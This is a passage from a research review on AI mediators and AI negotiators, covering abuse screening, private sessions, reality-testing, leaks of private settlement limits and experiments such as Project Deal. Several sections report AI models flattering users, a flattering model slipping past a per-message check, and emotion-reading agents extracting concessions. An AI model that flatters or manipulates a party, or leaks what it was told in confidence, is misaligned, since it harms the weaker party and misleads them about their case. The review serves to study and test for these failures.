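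Parents felt safer in both kinds of mediation than in court. About 87% of those who mediated thought the process suited their case, compared with 76% of those who went to court. Court cases took three times as long to resolve. Custody and parenting time did not differ significantly between mediation and court. Mediated documents were more likely than court documents to limit parents' arguments in front of their children (44% compared with 14%).

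About 43% of shuttle cases ended in agreement, compared with 22% of video cases. The higher agreement rate isn't enough reason to prefer shuttle mediation, because a frightened parent may agree too easily, and parents felt equally safe in both. The mediators' opinions are slightly better evidence for it. They considered shuttle mediation appropriate in 90% of the cases where they used it, and video mediation in 78%.

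*Intimate Partner Violence and Family Dispute Resolution* (Holtzworth-Munroe, Applegate and colleagues, 2021) followed up the trial. After a year, parents who had mediated no longer felt safer than those who had gone to court, but they didn't feel less safe either, according to the research review *Enhancing Safety for Separating Families Affected by Domestic and Family Violence*.

The trial is good evidence that some parents with a violent history can mediate without feeling less safe than they would in court. It can't show whether separation protected them better than joint mediation would have, because no group mediated in the same room. Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues also reject using their findings to make mediation compulsory for such parents.

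An AI mediator that talks to each parent separately resembles shuttle mediation, but the parents in the trial had far more protection. The building had guards, a metal detector and panic buttons, and the mediators had two extra days of training. The mediators also had a manual and expert consultation, according to *Preparing Mediators to Mediate Cases Reporting High IPV* (2021). A parent who uses an AI mediator on her phone at home has none of these protections. The researchers suggest testing shuttle mediation by video, with each parent seeing only the mediator. It would be sensible to test this with human mediators before trying it with software.

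### How language models respond to coercive control

An AI screen has to recognize abuse when someone describes it. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) tested seven widely used models on this in June 2026, using one invented situation in nine languages. A woman writes that her boyfriend wants to see her phone's location and got upset when she refused. She asks for help with a letter that apologizes, takes all the blame and promises to do what he says.

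The researchers varied the boyfriend's reason and how distressed he was, and collected 3,528 replies. They scored whether the model wrote the letter and, separately, whether it identified the tracking as control, challenged her self-blame and affirmed her right to decide.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter in all nine languages. The other five models together declined 76% of the time in Hebrew, 70% in English, 36% in Hindi and 20% in Chinese. The amount of text available in each language doesn't explain these differences, since the models declined more often in Catalan than in Spanish, which has more text. DeepSeek's model declined 84% of the time in English and 2% in Chinese. Chang and colleagues suggest that developers outside the English-speaking world may do less safety training in their own languages, but they could not test this.

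A mediator often has to notice what a letter means, and rarely has to refuse to write one. The gap between English and Chinese nearly disappears on this task. When the boyfriend's only stated reason was love, the five weaker models identified the tracking as control in 64% of English replies and 60% of Chinese ones, a poor result in both languages. These figures may understate what the models can do, because nobody had told them to look for abuse, and a model might detect the control without mentioning it.

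In some languages, the boyfriend's excuse also affected how often the models identified control. In Hindi, the same five models identified it in 83% of replies when he said he wanted to keep her safe, but in only 40% when he said that an ex had cheated on him. An AI mediator will often receive sympathetic explanations like this from the party who may be controlling, so it should assess the other party's account before reading them.

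Instructions can make a large difference to whether a model refuses to justify abuse. In an earlier preprint, *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), the same team asked six models to write justifications of digital abuse. Two usually refused, but they refused less often when the prompt described the victim as a partner rather than a stranger. When the prompt opened with a warning based on European law, all six refused almost every time. An operator should therefore test its own model with its own instructions, in every language it offers, and test again whenever the developer updates the model.

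### Getting a frightened person to answer

The woman in the letter test writes down all the information needed to recognize the abuse. Many real victims won't, so a model that recognizes every written description of abuse could still miss most of the abuse among its users.

Ballard and colleagues' trial gives some reason for optimism about AI screening, because parents reported violence on a paper form that their mediators never learned had happened. People filling in a form don't see anyone look shocked or seem to take sides, and the same may be true of people using software. But those parents were alone in a private room at a clinic, and the researchers had promised to keep their answers from the mediators. A service whose AI screen refers dangerous cases to a human can't make that promise. Rossi and colleagues called for research on whether people disclose more in an interview, on paper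 or online.

When someone answers screening questions at home, the other party may be able to see the screen. A man who monitors his partner's phone can read the conversation later, and the questions alone might make him angry. Asked whether she is alone, she may type "yes" because he is standing behind her. A human interviewer on video might hear another voice or see her glance at the door, though a careful abuser can prevent that.

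The software can reduce these risks. It should ask both parties the same questions, so that they don't suggest that one party has complained. A party who may have been abused should be able to tap her answers, leave no copy of them on her device, and choose a time and place for a private call. Answering "I would rather not say" should be enough to arrange that call.

Even with these precautions, a yes to a question about abuse is much more informative than a no. People can falsely report abuse, but someone under surveillance has a strong reason to falsely deny it. An evaluator can test whether the system elicits disclosure by having actors play people with a history of abuse who reveal it only when asked a specific question in private. In some tests, a second actor should sit beside the first and read the screen.

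### What screening errors mean in practice

Suppose that 1,000 couples apply for mediation and 200 of them involve serious coercion. An AI screen that flags 80% of those 200 couples (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the other 800 (its specificity) would find 160 coerced couples, miss 40 and raise 80 false alarms.

These rates are assumptions, because neither screening trial could measure sensitivity or specificity. The researchers knew what the parents reported but not what had happened. The table compares the example with a more cautious setting of the same screen and with a kind of dispute in which serious coercion is rare.

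| Per 1,000 disputes | Couples, standard setting | Couples, cautious setting | Disputes with 1% coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 80% and 90% | 95% and 70% | 80% and 90% |
| Coerced parties found | 160 | 190 | 8 |
| Coerced parties missed | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 80 | 240 | 99 |
| Flags that are correct | 67% | 44% | 7% |
| Cleared disputes that involve coercion | 1 in 19 | 1 in 57 | About 1 in 450 |

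At the standard setting, a third of the software's flags are false alarms, so a flag alone can't justify refusing mediation, let alone treating one parent as an abuser. But one in 19 of the couples it clears involves serious coercion, which is too many for the software to begin a family mediation on its own.

The cautious setting finds 30 more coerced couples but refers 190 more couples to a human, about six extra referrals for each extra couple found. The extra referrals seem worthwhile when the danger is physical. Where coercion is rare, more than nine in ten flags are false, so the first response should be a short private call.

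The human follow-up can also wrongly dismiss cases that the software found. Suppose the interviewer makes errors at the same rates as the software, but independently of it, and can dismiss a flag after one conversation. The interviewer would then wrongly clear 32 of the 160 coerced couples the software flagged, raising the total missed from 40 to 72. A single denial should therefore not be enough to dismiss a specific report of violence or threats.

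Asking the questions again would find 32 of the 40 couples the software missed if the second set of answers were independent of the first. The real number would probably be much lower, because someone who was too frightened to answer the first time may well be just as frightened the second time.

### What the software may decide alone

The software can safely make decisions that add protection and that a human can easily reverse. Without asking anyone, it may:

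- ask the screening questions and repeat them before each session
- keep the parties in separate conversations
- pause the mediation and refer it to a human
- let a low-risk dispute begin, such as one between a shop and a customer, if neither party's answers raise a concern

A trained human should take over in any of these situations:

- The parties are relatives or current or former partners, or they live together, whatever they answered.
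- Someone reports violence, threats, stalking or fear.
- Someone declines to answer, or may not be alone.
- A party's answers conflict, or she suddenly gives up something that she had insisted on.
- The operator hasn't tested the screen in the party's language.

The human then decides whether to proceed, adapt the process or refuse the case. The stopping rules for AI mediators apply until then.

In family disputes, this means that a human talks privately to each party in every case before mediation starts. That is 2,000 conversations for 1,000 couples, compared with 480 for only the flagged couples. An operator that can't afford them should probably not offer family mediation. The software is still useful, because mediators who worked without a questionnaire in Ballard and colleagues' study missed more than half of the reported violence. The interviewer should read each party's answers first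 and ask about specific acts even if every answer was no.

The operator could also use these conversations to check its screen, by counting the couples whom the software cleared and the interviewer did not. An operator that interviewed only flagged couples would never learn about the other 40. In deposit disputes, where a human rarely talks to anyone the software clears, the operator would need to call a random sample of the people cleared. If only one cleared dispute in 450 involves coercion, the operator would probably find no cases in 100 calls, so it would learn more from tests with actors.

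## Field studies of private sessions and reality-testing

Shuttle mediation may suit some parents with a history of violence, but mediators also separate parties who are in no danger. In a private session, a party can admit a weakness or name a figure she would not mention in front of the other side, and the mediator can question her case without embarrassing her. But only the mediator hears both accounts, so neither party can correct what the other said.

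In the field studies below, mediators chose their own methods rather than being randomly assigned them. When a bad result follows a long private session, the session may have caused it, or the parties may already have been likely to end up with a bad result.

### Caucus time in Maryland's small claims courts

Lorig Charkoudian led the research for the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016). Observers sat in on 116 cases in Baltimore and three Maryland counties and counted how often mediators used particular techniques. The researchers surveyed 269 people, including supporters who came with the parties, before and after the session. They reached 114 of these people by phone some months later and checked court records after a year.

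Private sessions, or caucuses, took up 8% of the average mediation session and 71% of the one that used them most. When caucuses took up a larger share of the session, people were more likely to report that the mediator had controlled the outcome, pressured them and kept issues from coming out. They were also less satisfied, and their sense of powerlessness grew. Months later, they had less confidence that they could talk to the other side and make a difference. More caucus time did not significantly change the chance of reaching an agreement.

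Cases with more caucus time also returned to court more often for enforcement. The study estimated that the odds of a return rose by about 80% with each extra ten percentage points of caucus time. This estimate is based on only 97 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 14% and 180%.

The researchers tested about twenty factors against eighteen outcomes, so some results are probably flukes. But caucus time had statistically significant links with five of the outcomes, all unfavorable, while chance alone would produce about one significant link. A companion study, the Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*, covered parents in custody disputes. Resolution Systems Institute, which reviewed both studies, reports that greater use of caucus was associated with poorer outcomes overall.

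Mediators often call a caucus because a session is going badly. The researchers therefore adjusted for the parties' attitudes and behavior and for whether anyone had called the police. They could not adjust for what they didn't see, such as a threat made the night before. The follow-up is also weak, since people who felt the mediator had listened to them were easier to reach.

These results are averages across all participants, which is the larger problem for protecting a weaker party. A confident landlord may find a caucus tedious while his tenant finds it a relief, and the study did not report results for weaker parties separately. It also did not measure whether the settlement amounts were fair.

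The results are still a reason for caution with AI mediators, because in many designs each party types to the software alone. That amounts to a caucus lasting the whole session, which is more caucusing than in even the most extreme Maryland case. Unless screening has raised a concern, it would be sensible to let the parties read each other's opening accounts and written offers, and to keep private sessions for screening, confidences and reality-testing.

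*What Difference Does ADR Make?*, by Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, compared small claims litigants who tried mediation or a similar process with others who went straight to trial. Those who tried it felt more empowered, and the cases that settled were less likely to return to court for enforcement within a year.

### Asking and telling

The Maryland observers also distinguished mediators' questions from their opinions. "Eliciting" meant asking the parties for solutions, summarizing those solutions and asking how they would work. When mediators did more of it, the parties tended to reach agreement more often, feel less pressured and return to court less often. "Offering" meant giving opinions and promoting the mediator's own solutions. The follow-up analysis also counted assessing the legal case as offering. Offering had no significant effect on the day of the mediation, but months later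 people whose mediators had done more of it were less satisfied with the outcome and less likely to think it was working.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of predicting what a judge would do, though it seems to count against mediators who do so. The observers also counted it as an opinion when a mediator told a personal story, praised both parties or finished someone's sentence. They recorded what mediators did but not how well, so an accurate prediction counted the same as a careless one. According to the Supreme Court of Ohio, an American Bar Association task force that reviewed research on mediators' techniques in 2017 advised caution about calling any technique "best."

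### Who got the money in Albuquerque

Unlike the Maryland study, which measured attitudes, LaFree and Rack (1996) measured money in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes*. They compared 312 small claims that judges decided in Albuquerque, New Mexico, with 154 that ended in a mediated payment. For each case, they divided the final amount by the amount claimed. Most of the minority parties were Hispanic. "Anglo" means non-Hispanic white.

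| Average share of the claim | Judge decided | Mediated |
|---|---|---|
| Received by Anglo men | 74% | 71% |
| Received by Anglo women | 60% | 69% |
| Received by minority men | 55% | 40% |
| Received by minority women | 65% | 46% |
| Paid by Anglo men | 57% | 62% |
| Paid by Anglo women | 68% | 49% |
| Paid by minority men | 69% | 66% |
| Paid by minority women | 75% | 65% |

Much of the difference came from the kinds of cases people had. Anglo men were more likely to bring debt-collection cases, which usually succeed, and to have a lawyer. When LaFree and Rack adjusted for such differences, the ethnic and gender gaps in court were no longer statistically significant. In mediation, minority men still received about 20 cents less per dollar claimed than Anglo men, or about $260 on an average claim. The adjustment may hide some real disadvantage, since not having a lawyer is one reason weaker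 parties lose.

The mediators worked in pairs, and the gap between Anglo and minority claimants depended on the mediators' ethnicity. With two Anglo mediators, Anglo claimants received 72% of their claims and minority claimants 37%. With one Anglo and one minority mediator, the figures were 76% and 41%. With two minority mediators, they were 61% and 50%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The gap narrowed both because minority claimants got more and because Anglo claimants got less. Only 16 minority claimants had two minority mediators, so this result needs repeating.

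In the cases LaFree and Rack studied, Anglo women who were sued paid a smaller share of the amount claimed than Anglo men did. Trina Grillo and other critics had feared that mediation would harm women, and these results don't support that fear for Anglo women, though LaFree and Rack warn that divorce may be different. Minority women who brought claims before two female mediators received an average of 6% of what they claimed, but there were only six of them.

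Several weaknesses make it hard to blame mediation itself:

- The researchers chose cases for mediation at random, but the parties could refuse, and claimants with lawyers refused more often.
- They left out 94 mediated cases that ended without agreement. A claimant who rejected a bad offer and went to court therefore doesn't appear in the mediation figures.
- They also left out settlements without money, such as a repair, which minority claimants accepted about twice as often as Anglo claimants.
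- Nobody independently judged how strong each claim was, so a low share could reflect a weak or inflated claim.

LaFree and Rack's account of the sessions makes bias more plausible. Respondents conceded less to minority claimants, who dropped their claims in 16.7% of cases, compared with 5.7% for Anglo claimants. In one vandalism case, a Hispanic man had witnesses, and his Anglo neighbors had already confessed to most of the damage. The two Anglo mediators described him as "rigid and authoritarian" and began helping the neighbors work out what they wanted.

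Satisfaction surveys would miss some of this. A Hispanic woman who owned a jewelry business sued an Anglo businessman for damaging a silver belt buckle, and settled for something other than money. She reported being "very satisfied" with the outcome, but she also told the researchers that she wasn't happy with the settlement and had not felt comfortable confronting him.

The Albuquerque program told its mediators not to give opinions on settlements or on what a court might do. Results were still unequal, and the rule may have left some claimants not knowing what they were giving up. An AI mediator should ask anyone about to drop a claim for nothing whether they know what it could be worth. Its operator should also count dropped claims and settlements without money, because average payments leave them out, and should break the counts down by group where the law allows it to collect that data.

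### Reality-testing step by step

A mediator can help a party value a claim without telling her what to accept. Suppose a freelance translator has sued a client over an unpaid $4,000 invoice. The client says the translation was full of errors and offers her $2,000.

1. In caucus, the mediator asks what she could do without a settlement. She could continue the lawsuit, hand the debt to a collection agency or give up. An agency that keeps a third of what it collects and succeeds half the time would be worth about $1,330 to her.
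2. They estimate her chances in court. What would she have to prove? Has the client used the translation or complained about it in writing? She decides that she has a 50% to 70% chance of winning and getting paid.
3. They add costs and delay. She expects to spend $250 on fees and lost work, and to wait four months.
4. They compare the result with the offer. Suing is worth between $1,750 and $2,550 to her, so $2,000 is neither clearly good nor clearly bad.
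5. She decides. If her rent is due she may take the $2,000, and if she has an email praising her work she may refuse it.

The mediator then does the same with the client, asking whether he can point to specific errors and why he published the translation if it was so bad.

### When only one side hears the doubts

The same questions become pressure to settle if the mediator asks only the translator. Suppose she thinks she has a 60% chance of winning, while the client thinks she has a 30% chance. She won't accept less than $2,150. He expects to spend $350 on the case, so he won't pay more than $1,550, and they can't settle.

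The mediator can get a settlement by changing either party's mind. If the client accepts the translator's view that her chance is 60%, he will pay up to $2,750, and the midpoint is $2,450. If she accepts his estimate of 30%, she will take anything above $950, and the midpoint is $1,250. The mediator reports one settlement either way, but at the midpoint the translator gets $1,200 more if the client is the one who changes his mind.

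A mediator who only wants a settlement will press whichever party gives in more easily. That is likely to be the party with no lawyer, less experience or an urgent need for money. Each question she is asked may be fair, since she could lose and would have to wait four months. But the process is unfair because nobody asks the client what happens if *he* loses.

An evaluator therefore has to look at both private sessions. They can record each party's estimate before and after the session and compare it with an independent expert's. Good reality-testing moves both parties towards the expert's figure. If the client really has the weaker case, equal scrutiny will weaken his position more, and a mediator can allow that and remain impartial.

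### Early software for divorcing couples

Researchers in Australia put parts of this process into software long before large language models existed. Split-Up, which John Zeleznikow helped develop, estimated how a family court would divide a couple's property. A couple could use the estimate to judge what would happen if they didn't settle.

In Family_Winner, a program by Emilia Bellucci and Zeleznikow, each spouse rated how much they cared about each item, and the program looked for trades. If one cared most about the house and the other about the pension, each could get what they valued more.

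A property division can satisfy both spouses' wishes and still ignore their legal rights. Suppose a court would give the wife 60% of the property because the children will live with her. A program designed to satisfy both spouses equally won't necessarily give her the extra 10%. She may also care so much about the children's schedule that the program treats her share of the pension as something she is willing to trade away. Zeleznikow and Bellucci developed Family_Mediator to address this problem by adding legal fairness to the bargaining.

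An AI mediator should likewise look for trades, but it should also show each party what the law would probably give them, so that they know when a trade means giving up something they are entitled to.

### Preparing a party with a language model

In 2026, Bergen and Kraus tested a preparation tool that replaces ratings with a conversation. Its eight phases include exploring the user's preferences, deciding what she could trade and considering the other side's view.

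The reality-testing questions in the tool's second version are useful, but the imaginary dispute between roommates was about chores, guests and quiet hours, where the law hardly matters. The translator could answer the same questions and still confidently overestimate her chances, and nothing in the published instructions would supply the legal information needed to correct her.

The tests also show how flattery can get past a check on single messages. In the first version, the checking module rejected only 2.6% of messages, although more than a third affirmed the user. Hearing "that's reasonable" twenty times in ten minutes may persuade someone that her case is better than it is, even though each instance is harmless on its own. Bergen and Kraus recommend monitoring the whole session. The stricter checking module in their second test rejected 22.2% of messages.

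A less flattering AI may do worse commercially. Users' trust in the AI rose significantly in the first test, but the smaller rise in the second could have been chance. These results may mean little because there were only 22 students, but an operator that chooses between versions by user ratings could end up with the more flattering one.

Bergen and Kraus also asked students how much each issue mattered to them. The ratings rose slightly after a conversation with the first AI version and fell after one with a human mediator. Bergen and Kraus interpret the rise as entrenchment and the fall as flexibility. But flexibility is a doubtful goal for a weaker party, because a tenant who cares less about her deposit after talking to a mediator may have become more reasonable or may have been talked out of a good claim.

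### Specifying reality-testing for an AI mediator

An AI mediator should give a range, because a single figure looks more certain than it is. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* describes a practitioner's test that used single figures. A language model read the documents in twelve disputes, estimated the possible outcomes at trial and proposed one settlement figure for each dispute. Every figure was within 10% of what the parties had agreed.

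These results are impressive if they hold up, but the practitioner carefully refined the prompts before getting them and does not report a test on new cases. Matching real settlements is also the wrong target for protecting a weaker party. If translators usually settle for too little because they need the money, a model that predicts their settlements perfectly will recommend that the next translator also settle for too little.

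For the translator, the software could display: "Suing is probably worth between $1,750 and $2,550 to you. The offer is $2,000." It should then show the assumption that matters most, here her chance of winning, and let her change it. When an offer falls inside the range, the software should not recommend accepting or refusing it.

Every number and legal rule should come with its source. The filing fee comes from the court's published list, the lost wages from the translator, and the waiting time from court statistics, if they exist. There is often no good data on the chance of winning a particular small claim. The software should label that figure as a guess, or leave it blank and refer her to an adviser.

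A language model can apply another state's rule or one that the legislature has repealed, and the weaker party is less likely to notice. The software should retrieve the official text and show its date and jurisdiction. Ordinary code can check that a quotation appears in the text, but a lawyer should check a sample of cases to see whether the rule fits the facts. Evaluators should include some questions where neighboring states' laws differ and some where the law has recently changed.

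Both parties should answer the same questions about what they must prove, what evidence they have, what the other side will show the judge, what the case will cost and what happens if they lose. The software should not let either party make an offer until both have answered them, unless someone wants to leave.

To test whether a model flatters the party it is talking to, an evaluator can give it the same facts twice, once as the translator and once as the client, and ask for that party's chance of winning. Only one of them can win, so the two answers should add up to about 100%. If the model gives the translator 75% and the client 60%, it is flattering at least one of them. If it gives them 40% and 35%, it is making at least one too pessimistic, which helps produce a settlement. A total of 100% doesn't prove either figure right, since the model could be consistently biased against translators,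 so the evaluator also needs expert estimates.

### How private statements leak into proposals

Suppose the translator tells the AI mediator in private that her rent is due and she would take $1,500. The client says in his own session that he could pay up to $2,750. If a single system holds both conversations, it can reveal her weak position without repeating what she said.

The simplest way for the system to leak her limit is to propose a low figure. If it suggests $1,600, the client can guess that she is willing to accept about that much. Its reactions to his offers could also reveal her limit. If it warns him that $1,300 is "unlikely to succeed" but doesn't warn him about $1,600, he knows roughly where her limit lies. If the system truthfully indicated whether each trial offer was above or below her limit, a patient client could narrow a $4,000 range to about $16 with eight offers.

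Keeping a separate copy of the model for each party solves only part of this problem. The client can't trick his copy into revealing a message it never received, and the software can't accidentally mention her rent in a summary meant for him.

Her own copy of the AI can still reveal her limit. If she has told it about the rent, it may draft a weak counteroffer or reply too eagerly, and the client will infer that she would settle for less. Before any message leaves her session, the software should warn her about anything that could do this, and she should then approve the exact text. Human mediators can make the same mistakes, but an operator can test software for them thousands of times.

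Someone or something also has to combine the parties' information if the mediator is to suggest a compromise. A small program could take a secret limit from each side and, if the limits overlap, propose the midpoint. With limits of $1,500 and $2,750, it would propose $2,125. The client could then work out her exact limit from the proposal and his own limit, although by then he may already have agreed to the price.

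This program would keep her secret until the end, but the secret would still lower her settlement. If her rent weren't due, she would have entered $2,150, the amount that suing is worth to her, and the midpoint would have been $325 higher, at $2,450.

The safer rule is to base suggested amounts only on what both parties can see, such as the invoice, the evidence and the law, and never on their private limits. The mediator will then miss some possible settlements, because it can't tell when the parties' limits overlap. It can still use private information that a party agrees to release. For example, if the translator would accept two monthly payments, the mediator can ask her permission to tell the client that and nothing about her rent.

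To check for leaks, an evaluator can run the same dispute many times with and without her private statement about the rent, keeping her public messages and the client's behavior the same. The proposals and messages sent to the client should not differ between the two sets of runs by more than chance. The evaluator should also compare their timing, since a counteroffer that arrives in ten seconds can reveal as much as a low figure.

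## Experiments with AI mediators and with unequal AI negotiators

Evaluators can test mediation software for leaks and flattery without real disputants, but to learn how an AI mediator affects the people who use it, researchers have to put people in a dispute and compare those who had the mediator with those who did not. Very few have done this. Other experiments study a newer source of unequal power, which is that one party may have a better AI negotiator than the other.

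### Angry sellers and an AI mediator

Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people online to play the seller in an invented dispute. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they can bargain over the refund, the two reviews and apologies.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played every buyer, and the sellers learned this afterwards. Each seller had an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators were 50 other online recruits, not professionals. The AI mediator consisted of two GPT-5 models from August 2025. After each message, the smaller model rated how much the dispute needed an intervention on a scale from one to ten, and the larger model wrote one if the rating was above seven. Human and AI mediators were told, in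 nearly identical instructions, to let the parties settle by themselves if possible, but to step in if the discussion turned hostile, stalled or involved an unreasonable demand.

Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotion in each message on a scale from 0 to 1. The sellers' negative emotion (anger, fear and sadness combined) averaged 0.24 just before the AI mediator wrote and 0.18 just after. Their negative emotion did not fall significantly after human mediators' messages. Because people often calm down after an outburst anyway, Hale and Gratch also checked the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in, and found no significant fall there either.

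This is fairly good evidence that the AI mediator's messages made the sellers write less angrily, but much weaker evidence about fear, which matters more for a weaker party. When Hale and Gratch checked a sample of the scores against human readers' judgments, the correlation was moderate for anger (0.58) but near zero for fear (0.03).

| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
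| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | None |
| Disputes that ended in impasse | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |

The differences in impasse could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). With about 50 disputes in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more, so a smaller real effect may exist. About half of the disputes ended in impasse, compared with about one in five in the dataset that supplied the scenario, where people played both sides. GPT-4o may have been a harder opponent than a human buyer.

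Hale and Gratch also measured joint gains, the combined value of a deal to both parties. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues according to how much each issue mattered. When the two sides cared about different issues, and so had more to trade, their joint gains tended to be higher with an AI mediator than with a human one, but the result was marginal (p = 0.056, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05).

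The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The AI's suggestions were also more specific. In one dispute, it suggested that the buyer either apologize briefly in exchange for store credit and a deleted review, or return the jersey for a full refund. A human mediator told the parties that both would have to compromise.

Finding trades was easier in this experiment than it would be in practice, because both kinds of mediator could see both sides' point allocations. A real mediator has to get this information from the parties, and an experienced company may misstate its priorities to get a better trade. The AI's frequent suggestions may also leave people less satisfied later. In the Maryland small claims study, people whose mediators offered more opinions and solutions were less satisfied months afterwards. Hale and Gratch did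 not follow up with their sellers.

### What walking away was worth

Hale and Gratch did not vary the parties' power, and their payment rule removed a large imbalance in the story. Disputants earned $3.50 for taking part and up to $3.00 more for a good deal. If either side walked away, neither the parties nor the mediator got a bonus, and the researchers scored the outcome as zero for both sides.

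In the story, though, a seller who leaves without a deal keeps the buyer's money. The sellers gave an average of 38.9 points to refusing the refund and 15.7 to keeping their own review up, so having no deal would have been worth about 55 points to the average seller. The refund was worth 57 points to the buyer, who without a deal would have kept only a negative review worth 14. A real buyer in this position has a much worse BATNA than the seller, unless a card company will refund the purchase.

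Suppose the buyer and seller agree on half a refund and both delete their reviews. By the sellers' average preferences, this deal is worth about 50 points to the seller, slightly less than the 55 he would have by walking away. If the buyer also apologizes, the deal is worth about 65 to him, and both sides do better than they would without a deal. The experiment measured both deals against a baseline of zero and counted both as large gains, so it can't show whether a mediator led anyone into a settlement worse than walking away.

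The human mediators also had a financial reason to want a settlement, since they could earn an extra $1.50 to $3.00 only if the parties agreed. Professional codes discourage or forbid this kind of fee.

A better test of safeguards would pay people for walking away and vary the amount. A researcher could give some sellers a private alternative worth $2.50 and others one worth 50 cents, with the rest of the dispute unchanged. An AI mediator that protects people would produce more impasses among sellers with the better alternative. If it got both groups to accept the same deals, it would be persuading some sellers to take less than they would get by walking away.

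### When the anger is justified

The AI mediator calmed the sellers, who were refusing to give a refund in the scenario. A language model played the customer with the complaint, so the experiment can't show what happens when an AI mediator calms a person who has good reason to be angry.

Suppose the tenant in the deposit dispute calls the landlord a thief, says she has photographs, and promises to file in small claims court on Monday. Her anger score would fall if she dropped only the insult, which she could do without weakening her position. It would also fall if she stopped mentioning the photographs and the court, gave up, or was busy answering the mediator's latest proposal.

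Hale and Gratch cite experiments on ordinary deal-making in which displays of anger won concessions, although in disputes anger more often provokes anger in return. They also cite a survey of professional mediators, most of whom encouraged the parties to express emotion freely. But a vulnerable person may not answer anger with anger. A frightened tenant might therefore seem calm from the start, and an AI mediator that steps in when it detects hostile language would not do so.

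In earlier studies, people rated mediators' messages without seeing what effect the messages had. In 2024, Tan and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes and compared GPT-4o's interventions with their own. Raters judged the model's messages as good as the human ones or better in 84% of the disputes. They judged its choice of intervention as good or better in 62%, but that figure includes ties. They preferred the model's choice in 22 disputes and the human's in 19. Neither the writers nor the raters had training in mediation. In *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (2025), Hale, Kim and colleagues similarly found that people thought GPT's messages were more likely to lead to a resolution than those of novice human mediators.

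One dispute in Tan and colleagues' study shows why such ratings can mislead. Someone asks for their picture to be removed from social media, and the person who posted it refuses and makes fun of them. The human mediator wrote that keeping the picture up without consent was illegal and that it had to come down. GPT-4o called for respect and proposed posting a different picture that both found funny. The rater preferred GPT-4o's message, and raters generally marked down messages that assigned fault. Perhaps a mediator should not issue legal rulings, but GPT-4o's proposal left out the possibility that the person had a right to have the picture removed.

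A mediator that aims for settlements has a reason to calm everyone, whatever the merits of their claims. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), a simulation in which AI models played both sides of a sale, angry buyers reached a deal less than 2% of the time, compared with 20% to 39% for happy buyers.

To test for this, an evaluator could write pairs of disputes in which a tenant uses the same angry words but has a strong claim in one version and a weak claim in the other. The mediator should discourage insults in both. In the strong version, the tenant should still ask for her money and cite her evidence after she calms down, and her settlement should be clearly higher than in the weak version. If both versions settle for the same amount, the mediator is treating a justified complaint as a problem of tone.

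The operator should also keep emotion scores away from any software that negotiates for a party. In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), a negotiating agent that learned to read each person's emotions drew larger concessions and got a slightly better result for itself than a version with a generic emotion reader. The participants' results did not change significantly, so any harm was small, but a landlord's software could use the same information against a worried tenant.

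### Project Deal

When a landlord and a tenant each use an AI system to bargain, the landlord might pay for the best one available while the tenant uses a free one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the best experiment so far on how much the weaker side loses from such a gap, because it used real people and real goods.

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic set up a market among 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Its model Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's chat platform, without consulting the people they represented. In the version of the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

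Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Participants learned of this difference only after answering a survey on the results.

| Measure | Opus users compared with Haiku users | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
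| Deals completed | About two more per person | Very unlikely (p = 0.001) |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Unlikely (p = 0.030) |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Unlikely (p = 0.015) |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | Quite possibly (p = 0.378) |
| Fairness of deals, where 4 is the midpoint | 4.05 compared with 4.06 | Practically no difference |

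The average item sold for about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly 12% or 13% of the price. Some gaps were much larger. One buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling and $65 for the same bike when Opus was. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus, though those averages cover different items.

The participants mostly did not notice the difference. Anthropic showed them their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could be due to chance. A real user would have only one result and could not make this comparison.

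The fairness ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Each end of the scale meant unfairness to a different party. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, people who lost money in both roles would have given ratings on both sides of the midpoint, and the average would still be about 4. The satisfaction ratings don't have this problem, but they came from a group too small to confirm a difference that some people may have noticed.

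The participants were also Anthropic employees who had volunteered to trade with colleagues, using money they had been given. None of them was in a dispute. A seller with an unwanted bike can wait for another buyer, but a tenant can recover her deposit from only one landlord, so a weak agent could cost her more. Anthropic adds that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, which would exaggerate the effect on prices.

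### Simulated sales and later replications

Before Project Deal, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models as buyers and sellers in simulated sales of cars, electronics and property. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared sales between two copies of it with sales in which a weaker model replaced one copy.

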